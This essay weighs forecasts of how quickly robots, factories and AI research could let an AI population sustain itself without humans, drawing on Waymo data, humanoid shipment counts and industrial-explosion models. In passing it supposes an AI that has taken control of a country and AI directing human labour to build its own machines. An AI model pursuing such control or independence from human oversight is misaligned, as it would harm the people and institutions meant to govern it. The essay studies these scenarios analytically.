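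In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with all the characteristics of a human worker to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. No such prototype exists yet, so that period hasn't begun. He bases the estimate on driverless cars and delivery robots.

### Driverless cars since 1987

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recounts the history of driverless cars through his own encounters with them. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest on mock city streets, convinced people that such cars might be practical. In 2012 one of Google's cars took him onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. In August 2026 he tried to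 get home in San Francisco in a taxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, but it dropped him somewhere else after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Waymo grew quickly once it had a service that people would pay for. Human Progress, quoting TechCrunch, reports that weekly paid rides rose from 10,000 to 200,000 in two years, doubling about every five and a half months. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts weekly paid rides at 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. The doubling from 250,000 to 500,000 took eleven months. Waymo has announced no higher number since, and in mid-November a spokesperson still said "over half a million".

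Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive repeated the target in February (Claims Journal, 2026). FutureSearch now considers that highly improbable and puts the true figure between 550,000 and 700,000, because the cars' weekly mileage has risen by about half since the spring. The fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November, a pace of roughly 70% a year. At that rate, Waymo would have a million cars in about ten years.

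On average, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles and found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

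California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways despite their good average record, because they kept making one mistake. On November 5 three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and won't lift the ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo, which says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had also taken its cars off freeways in May after similar incidents.

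The cars also still need people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests for help from cars in unclear situations but don't steer, and the cars' software can reject their answers. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, also counts the agents whom passengers call for help and the gig workers who come out to shut doors left open.

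Filling 70 seats around the clock takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, which is very few for a taxi service of this size. But at the same ratio, 100 million robots would need 2.3 million people on duty at once. An AI population with such robots could be highly productive and still depend on a human workforce the size of a large city.

### The robots that brought lunch

About six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University to see delivery robots from a company called Starship, which were wheeled boxes that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked, people found them useful, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company is far bigger today, but its robots are still uncommon.

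Lee says he can't tell exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He guesses that the robots took more engineering to make reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that the business never earned much per delivery. Brooks points out that at least three people take part in every delivery of this kind. Somebody puts the food in, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator stands by in case the robot gets into trouble, so the robot saves only the walk.

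So a machine can work, need no further invention, and still spread slowly because it isn't worth much more than the person it replaces. That concern applies to household robots, but less to a robot that could keep a chip factory running, because the factory's owner would pay far more for it than a student pays to have a sandwich delivered. Lee's account also covers only one company, and he isn't sure of the explanation himself.

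### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks distinguishes four stages of a technology and thinks people make bad predictions because they see how fast one stage moves and expect the next to move just as fast.

| Stage | How long it takes | Brooks's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first models in 1943 to the image recognition of 2012 |
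| Hype builds up | About a year in his example | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, whose descendant Linux won over Microsoft in 2012 |
| The technology reshapes the world economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

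Brooks adds that once a laboratory technique works, a gold rush often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Robot control looks like that now, and someone who watched only the latest test results could easily expect robots to spread through the economy at the same speed. Keeping his distinction in mind is a good way to avoid that mistake.

His numbers are harder to accept, partly because he starts counting too early. He dates the Linux example from 1969, although nobody began writing Linux until 1991. The Munich car of 1987 was a research demonstration, so by his own scheme the next two decades belong to the first stage. Waymo has had a product it could sell in quantity only since about 2023, and its weekly rides have grown at least fiftyfold since then. Most of the 39 years since Munich went into making the car work. A forecaster who allows ten years for robot software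 to mature and then adds 39 for deployment is therefore counting many of the same years twice.

Brooks also picked a handful of famous technologies that took a long time, and those can't tell us what is typical. A fair test would be to list every machine that had won its first thousand paying customers by some date, then count how many went on to reach a million and how long they took. Brooks hasn't done this, though the result might well support him, since plenty of machines never reach a million.

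The cleaning robots made by a company he co-founded only partly fit his argument. The company has put 55 million of them into homes, which shows that robots can reach the tens of millions. But that took more than two decades, and these are small wheeled machines that do one job.

Some of the delays came from waiting for a component. In 1985 Brooks published a paper on how a moving robot could map its surroundings by recognising places it had already visited. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls that hundreds of people worked on the problem and that a practical solution took about thirty years. Cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were producing because of the demand for deep learning, then made it practical at large scale. A robot company founded today can buy the chips and the mapping software, so it has no reason to repeat that wait.

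When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in all his examples had also believed their time was different. He's right that the reader offered no evidence, but he also offered no evidence that adoption still takes as long as it used to.

Brooks has earned some trust as a forecaster. On January 1, 2018, he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now considers that prediction safe, since he expected Waymo to grow from five major cities to ten in 2026 and didn't think it could go from ten to fifty in a year. By late October, FutureSearch counted Waymo in 15 cities, so it would need to more than triple that number. That is still very unlikely in 2027, especially after the freeway ban, though less far-fetched than he thought in the summer. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" comes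 true whether the thing happens in 2029 or 2060. His record shows that he is good at seeing through hype, which is a different skill from estimating how long something will take.

### Why machines that work still spread slowly

Rare failures become frequent in a large fleet. Waymo's cars now drive about 6 million miles a week, so a failure that happens once in ten million miles occurs about every twelve days. Rare failures are also slow to remove, because when failures are ten times rarer, engineers need ten times as much driving to see the same number of them. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

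Repair worries him at least as much. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs fixing after a few days, whereas a human body lasts for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it, however clever it is.

The sooner robots wear out, the longer it takes to build up a large working fleet. If makers double their output every year and robots last three years, seven-eighths of all those ever built are still working. If they last one year, half are, and the fleet reaches any given size a year later than it would if robots never wore out. If they last a week and nobody can repair them, only about 1.3% are working and the delay is more than six years. Once the fleet stops growing, shorter-lived robots also need more replacements. Keeping 100 million robots in service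 would take 10 million new ones a year if each lasted ten years, and 100 million a year if each lasted one.

Lee is less worried about cost. Once a factory is producing in quantity, he says, the price falls predictably each time production doubles. If each doubling of the total built cut the cost by 20%, a humanoid that cost $30,000 today would cost about $2,700 by the time makers had built 100 million. He doubts whether customers will want that many. For most jobs, they can already buy a simpler, cheaper and more durable machine that does 90% of the work, with a person to set the box of parts beside it. A humanoid has to be a better deal than the machine and the person combined.

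A company that has made a few thousand robots may still be unable to make a million. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and organising supply, quality control, delivery and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". It had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Waymo has had an easier time with the vehicle itself, because it can buy cars from companies such as Hyundai, but it still needed a $16 billion investment round in February to pay for its expansion (Waymo, 2026).

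Sales of a working machine can also fall. Millions of people drive electric cars, but electric cars' share of the American market fell after reaching a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025. Brooks explains that buyers had hurried to get a subsidy before the government withdrew it, and that several manufacturers then cut production.

Regulation slows deployment much more in some places than in others. Waymo's co-chief executive says the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. New demands can also appear after a service is running. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the use of remote assistants, and that about half of Waymo's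 assistants work in the Philippines. His office wants far stricter safeguards for these assistants when a car has no safety driver.

A robot behind a factory fence would face fewer of these obstacles than a driverless taxi, and a government determined to have robots could waive many of the rules. An AI that had already taken control of a country wouldn't need permits. So the history of driverless cars probably overstates how much regulation would delay an industrial robot. It may understate the other delays, because a driverless car does one job on roads its makers have mapped.

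### Skills that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of that isn't in any manual. An AI population with perfect robots could have the same trouble when first left without humans.

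Cotra gives two replies. First, companies will train AI systems on this know-how while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. Second, AI systems may become so good at learning that they can pick up an unfamiliar job from the textbooks and by trial and error, even if they do it badly at first.

Lee questioned how profitable this would be, since most of the routine work in a chip plant is probably automated already. If the plant wouldn't run much faster without its people, he said, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be very profitable, and suspected that the main obstacle might be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America. If he is right, anyone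 who can get that expertise into a machine would earn a large reward. This supports Cotra's view of the incentive but leaves open how long the work would take.

Chip production also limits how fast an AI could learn by trial and error. A wafer spends around three months in an advanced plant, so an AI that judged its settings by the finished chips would get about four rounds of learning a year. Trying many settings at once and measuring the wafers along the way would help a lot, but the AI still couldn't run millions of trials in an afternoon, as it can when learning chess.

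Lee's thought experiment is harsher than the future Cotra expects because it removes all the human experts overnight. Cotra forecasts that AI systems will take over the work during the next ten years, while the experts are still there to teach them. Clara Collier noted in the debate that AI is least likely to learn this way from people further up the supply chain, at mines and in small firms that make one obscure part, because automating their work pays less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn those jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

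### From 54,000 humanoids to 100 million

Cotra asked Lee whether, if robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate that growth until there were enough robots. Lee said manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has begun, and repeated his worry about repair. So they largely agree on the method but disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

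Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are, and estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a worldwide total of about 19,100. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese estimate of more than 40,000.

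The latest figures are from December 4. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, more than triple the 16,000 that Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports for all of 2025.

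To see how long 100 million would take, let N be the number of robots built in the first year and g the factor by which output grows each year. After n years, the total built is

N × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

If first-year output is 20,000 machines and output doubles every year, the total reaches 1.26 million (20,000 × 63) after six years and passes 100 million shortly after the twelfth year. If output doubles every six months, it quadruples each year (g = 4), and the total passes 100 million in about seven years.

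With 54,000 as the starting figure and January 2026 as the starting date, the total passes each mark in these years:

| Growth in yearly output | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2031 | 2042 | 2048 |
| 75% | 2030 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Doubling | 2030 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Tripling | 2029 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Quadrupling (doubling every six months) | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 |

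The figure of 100 million comes from the bottom of Lee's range, and an AI population might need many more or many fewer machines. This hardly matters at high growth rates, because a tenfold larger target adds only about two years if output triples annually. At 50% annual growth, it adds about six years.

The growth rate matters much more than the disputed starting figure. The highest count for the first half of 2026 is about twice the lowest, and if output doubles every year, starting with twice as many robots brings the date forward by only one year. Reaching a total of 100 million between 2036 and 2041, the horizon of 10 to 15 years, requires output to grow by between 60% and 115% every year. Lee's 10 to 20 years would require growth of between about 40% and 115% a year if he had counted from January 2026. A person could in good faith estimate 10 to 15 years from these figures, or seven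 and a half if they expected output to keep tripling.

Professional forecasts fall near the slower end. IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. Read as a yearly figure, that means growth of about 75% a year from 54,000, a pace that would produce the hundred-millionth robot near the end of 2038. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia, another research firm, thinks shipments could exceed a million a year by the early 2030s. But analysts have been too cautious lately. Fortune also reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's sales to reach around 28,000 this year, and Chinese makers had probably passed that by September.

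There are good reasons to expect growth to slow. If output doubled every year until 2036, makers would build 55 million humanoids that year, compared with the roughly 90 million motor vehicles the world now builds annually. Waymo's growth slowed at a far smaller scale. But growth could speed up if robots became much more useful or if AI improved the factories that build them.

The robots' uses are a bigger problem for this estimate than their number. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of new humanoids went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%. If only the robots in that combined 18% count as working, the starting figure is below 10,000, and with yearly doubling the hundred-millionth working robot arrives in 2039 instead of 2036. Counterpoint forecasts that logistics, manufacturing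 and the car industry will take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. That looks doubtful, because most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

Theme parks may still affect the date, because they pay for factories. Suppose the full prototype that Lee is waiting for appears in 2031. If output has doubled every year until then, makers will already be building about 1.7 million humanoids a year, and they could reach a total of 100 million by the end of 2036, five or six years after the prototype. Some of the older robots might even be able to run its software. If the market for dancing robots disappears in 2028, the factories will still be small when the prototype arrives, and Lee's 10 to 20 years, counted from 2031, will end between 2041 and 2051.

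## Estimate how far AI research could shorten that time

Forecasts of robot production usually assume that people will run it. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* assumes ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers, and doesn't try to model a superintelligent AI directing the work. The strongest argument for a short timeline is that a superintelligent AI will direct production.

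Cotra sets out the case in Planned Obsolescence as a chain:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. Their research produces systems that can learn a new skill from far less data.
3. Those systems learn to run robots, mines, power equipment and chip plants.
4. Production then depends mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

Cotra thinks the first link is close because AI agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave notes for them. Once losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, a company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects the remaining humans would only slow the research down within another year.

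The second link depends on that acceleration, which would have to fix a known weakness in AI agents. In January, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they still lagged behind people in several abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. For the third link, she points out that robots are improving for the same reasons that language models did, with bigger networks, more data and more imitation of people. For the fourth, she argues that AI companies face little regulation, already automate whatever they can, and can try to take over a supplier's part of the work if it is slow to automate.

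In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any job done from a computer. It could then use human labour to build machines for itself. She thought AI might need only a year or two to control enough of these machines to make more chips and more AI, though she was very unsure how hard that would be.

So far, we can observe only the first link and a little of the third. The second and fourth are inferences about systems that don't exist yet.

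### What AI contributes to AI research

Clark's *Automating AI Research* collects public evidence that AI can already do most of the engineering. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer, but several of his examples come from outside the company. In one test, an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model has to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

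AI did less well when it had to train other models. In a test of improving small language models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by professional teams. Clark nevertheless thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but he doubts that it needs to, because the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it.

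There is less evidence about whether AI can come up with good research ideas and judge them. In an Anthropic experiment that Clark describes, a researcher gave a team of AI agents an AI safety research direction to explore, and the agents found methods that scored better than the company's own. The experiment was small, and the methods didn't carry over to a production model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

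Both tests used problems whose answers are easy to score, but much research isn't easy to score. AI working without people would also have to recognize when a promising result was false. If AI did 90% of the work but still relied on people to catch false results, research without them might make no progress.

### Longer tasks and faster programmers

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. The best model reached about 12 hours in February 2026. At the faster pace, a model would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the summer of 2027, and at the slower pace in early 2028.

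METR can't easily check whether models are keeping to either pace. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests include too few long tasks. The test tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier work. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they can't keep multiplying that share once it is large.

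The AI Futures Project long used this trend to forecast when AI would reach what it calls the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group then added a method it prefers, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

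Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times the unaided speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

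The starting value is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their speedup at four times on average. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, reaching 20 would take nearly nine doublings, or about three years and eight months.

Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because three methods gave him about the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may unconsciously have picked values that suited its existing views. The group has graded its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that AI has advanced at about 70% to 90% of the pace described there. In its *Q3.5* update in November, the group expected an AI researcher better than any human in 2027. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows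 AI down.

Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If programming were half the work in a project and AI did it 20 times faster, the whole project would go less than twice as fast. Much of the other half may be training runs, which occupy chips for weeks or months no matter how many AI researchers there are. AI researchers could partly get around this delay by testing ideas on small models and choosing their large experiments better. When the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model, AI progress after the Automated Coder became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely, but progress didn't stop. The physical time that training takes therefore seems to slow the first step in the chain, but not prevent it.

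### From code to objects

An automated laboratory might keep getting better at code and mathematics while its robots remained clumsy. Software can check a program or a proof in seconds, but finding out whether a robot can free a rusted bolt requires letting it try. Simulators meant to avoid such trials are least accurate on friction and bending, which matter most for handling objects.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require the necessary spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning along the way. He also thinks it wouldn't need humanlike hands. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, a cable-operated device with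 two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

The split hook is good evidence against the claim that fine work requires a fine hand. It is weaker evidence against the claim about skill, because the person wearing the hook had spent years learning how objects behave. Binder's argument also assumes an AI that can do every remote job, and he says current systems are not close to that.

Some direct evidence shows that general ability carries over to robots. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor with XDOF's real robot. METR found exponential trends in other fields similar to the one in software, but starting from very different levels, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If time horizons for physical work are a thousand times shorter than for software but grow just as fast, robots are about ten doublings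 behind and would reach any given level three and a half to five and a half years after AI reached it in software. They would take longer if physical skills improved more slowly, and nobody has measured that for long enough to know.

Learning from far less data would shorten the wait, since an AI could then learn a repair job from a few attempts. People learn this way, so we know it is possible. Generalist's one-demonstration model is a step in that direction, but human researchers built it, and its tasks were short. Cotra's argument requires AI systems doing the research to go much further. We can't tell from the evidence Clark collects whether they will, because most of it concerns engineering, and he says it isn't yet clear how much of the research itself AI can automate.

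### The industrial explosion

Suppose all of that succeeds, and AI can run any machine a person can. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suggest that robots able to build robot factories will then set off a feedback loop in industry, as AI that improves AI does in software. They wrote the paper for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and call it a rough note. They expect the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly, because a company can copy a finished AI system millions of times at once, while each robot has to be built in a factory.

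In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better-run organisations could triple output, and people leaving office jobs that AI had taken over could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains would bring physical output to about ten times today's level without any new robots. This seems optimistic, because the tripling assumes that almost every company could do about as well as today's best, and many of the best have advantages that advice can't provide, such as newer equipment. But this stage could begin before robots work well, and it gives an AI another way to get physical work done despite their limits.

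In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and make more robots. A whole set of factories would copy itself, each making parts for machines that make other parts, rather than any single robot copying itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines so small that they copy themselves much faster than a factory can.

How quickly the second stage could begin depends on how long the machines take to double their number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways:

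- American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment they owned. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could halve that or better.
- A humanoid that could do everything a manual worker does, working day and night at twice the average pace, would do about $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for its own construction in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and replacing the paid human brainwork that goes into each robot shortens it to about one.

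They trust the first estimate more. The main text concludes that the doubling time is about a year, but the appendix with the calculations ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The doubling time should then shrink, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes T years and the pace doubles after every k doublings. The first k doublings take kT years, the next k take half as long, the next k half as long again, and the total approaches

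kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

With T = 1 and k = 3, the number of robots is eight times larger after three years, 64 times larger after four and a half, and 512 times larger after five years and three months. The formula would make it infinite after six years, which is impossible, so a shortage of energy, materials or something else would slow growth first. The table gives the corresponding limit for other values in their range, taking "a few years" as three.

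| First doubling takes | Pace doubles after 1 doubling | After 3 | After 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 18 years | 30 years |

Someone who accepts the whole theory can therefore still expect the explosion to take anywhere from two to thirty years. A forecast depends on T and k as much as on whether the explosion could happen at all, which is what the theory's defenders and critics often argue about. Nobody has good data on either T or k for general-purpose robots.

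Binder has better data on the first doubling. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machinery used to make aluminium. He combined these with John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts its output back into production. Binder replaced workers with robots and chips, kept the production methods of 2017, and found that output would double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

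An economy can't start at that speed, because today's factories mostly serve consumers and only a few make machine tools and other equipment for building more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* identifies the need to rebuild the economy around those few as the main limit on early growth. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. So even an AI that could do every human job today would need several years to build a large robot workforce under his assumptions, which leave out any technology it might invent along the way.

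### Converting car plants

During the Second World War, car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many robots a similar conversion could produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, factories could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take under five years.

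Weight is a crude way to compare them, because a press that stamps car doors can't make finger joints. Todd also admits that some part, such as a particular sensor, might run short, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing to tell him whether the conversion is feasible. If it isn't, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if production doubled annually. He guesses, though, that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past.

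In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo compares this with the wartime production of combat aircraft. From a quick look at the data, he thinks production grew about tenfold in the first one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If the full prototype appeared in 2031 after years of doubling, a similar jump in the first year or two would bring the hundred-millionth robot forward from the end of 2036 to between late 2034 and late 2035.

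In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki used archive records of American aircraft production and found that productivity rose most in the plants with the least spare capacity. This supports the idea that a shortage of factories can itself speed up learning. But those plants had human workers, who could learn a new job on the same day that the aircraft design changed. To expand as fast, a robot plant would need either people or robots that could learn new jobs that quickly.

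### Shortages and leftover jobs

A rapid build-out could also run short of money or materials. Binder expects investors to compete so hard for machinery and construction workers that the prices of physical goods rise at first, but he thinks huge returns would attract the money. If a $30,000 robot did the work of someone paid $30 an hour around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Returns that high depend on the robot doing the whole job. A robot that does 90% of it and needs a person for the rest saves much less, and Lee expects most robots to be of that kind for a long time.

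On materials, Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or improved mining methods. They add that the human body is made of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, so scarce ones can't be essential to a capable machine. Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow an automated economy. He makes an exception for oil, because replacing it with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

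These replies are convincing about the quantity of material in the ground but less so about speed, because the economies that found those substitutes were growing by a few percent a year and often had decades to find them. An economy that doubled every year would have to find them much faster. Cost can also be a poor guide to how much an input matters, since a plant that lacks one cheap part can't finish its product. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their estimate ignores this kind of problem and that a single slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else.

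A few jobs might resist automation altogether. Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This is a strong argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could sustain itself without people. If everyone on Earth worked on those remaining tasks, the economy could be twenty times larger than today's and its AI extremely powerful, but the AI would still depend on billions of people and the economy would collapse if they died.

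People who doubt that growth will explode often suspect that an obstacle nobody has listed will slow it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that these doubters start from the past 150 years, when growth in rich countries stayed near 2% a year through electrification, television and computers. Those who expect an explosion start from the past 10,000 years, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year. They reply that each specific obstacle they have examined would lower peak growth but still leave it far above 2%. I don't expect either history to settle the question for a particular industry, but the doubters' history is a good reason to lengthen any schedule that leaves no time for unexpected obstacles.

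### Skipping the robots

The chain might not need millions of robots if AI first invented tiny self-copying machines. Cotra, who brought them up in her debate with Lee, thinks they might come first, while Davidson and Hadshar put them last, after the robot factories.

Small machines would multiply quickly because, like small organisms, they have more surface for their weight and can take in material faster. Some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies can double in days, while *The Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about six weeks for rats. If a gram of machines doubled every day and always had enough energy and raw materials, it would become a million tonnes in 40 days. There would then be almost no deployment lag, and the date would depend on how long the machines took to invent.

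To be useful, that invention would need to follow an AI's instructions or switch at the right moment from copying itself to building other things. Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build complex machinery, and point out that nobody can program a fruit fly the way they can program a computer.

Lee suspects that living things depend on a kind of technology we don't have, and he gave this as a reason to doubt that robots will match the human body. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Nor can any factory make a steel finger that heals when cut. But Cotra suggested that if biology has the better technology, a very intelligent AI might go straight to using it.

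Lee and Cotra disagree because neither has a past case to go by. Lee's guess of decades fits how long new technologies have often taken, but Cotra doubts that this pattern applies to researchers far more intelligent than any person. AI has recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, which shows how fast it can discover things by reasoning alone. But greater intelligence doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some research may not speed up until industry has expanded enough to build the equipment for it. Cotra's best reply is that a more intelligent researcher would need fewer experiments and could run many at once, though running them at once isn't possible when each depends on the result of the last.

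Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years, by any route, at less than 10%, so he must give this route less than 10% too. Cotra doesn't think anyone knows enough to put its chance very low, and slow progress in robotics wouldn't change her mind.

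## Decide how much weight a present limitation deserves

Lee treats the clumsiness of today's robots and decades of slow progress in physical machines as good evidence about the 2030s and 2040s. Cotra thinks they are weak evidence about what far more capable AI systems could do. Knowing how often people have been wrong about similar limitations, and in which direction, helps in judging between these views.

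It is a mistake to assume that a limitation will last. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. On November 20, 2026, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone who had judged AI's prospects in mathematics by its multiplication would have badly underestimated them.

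The opposite mistake is to extend a trend into a field where nobody has measured it. For example, METR measured its time horizons on software tasks, so we can't use them to predict when a robot will be able to replace a burnt-out transformer.

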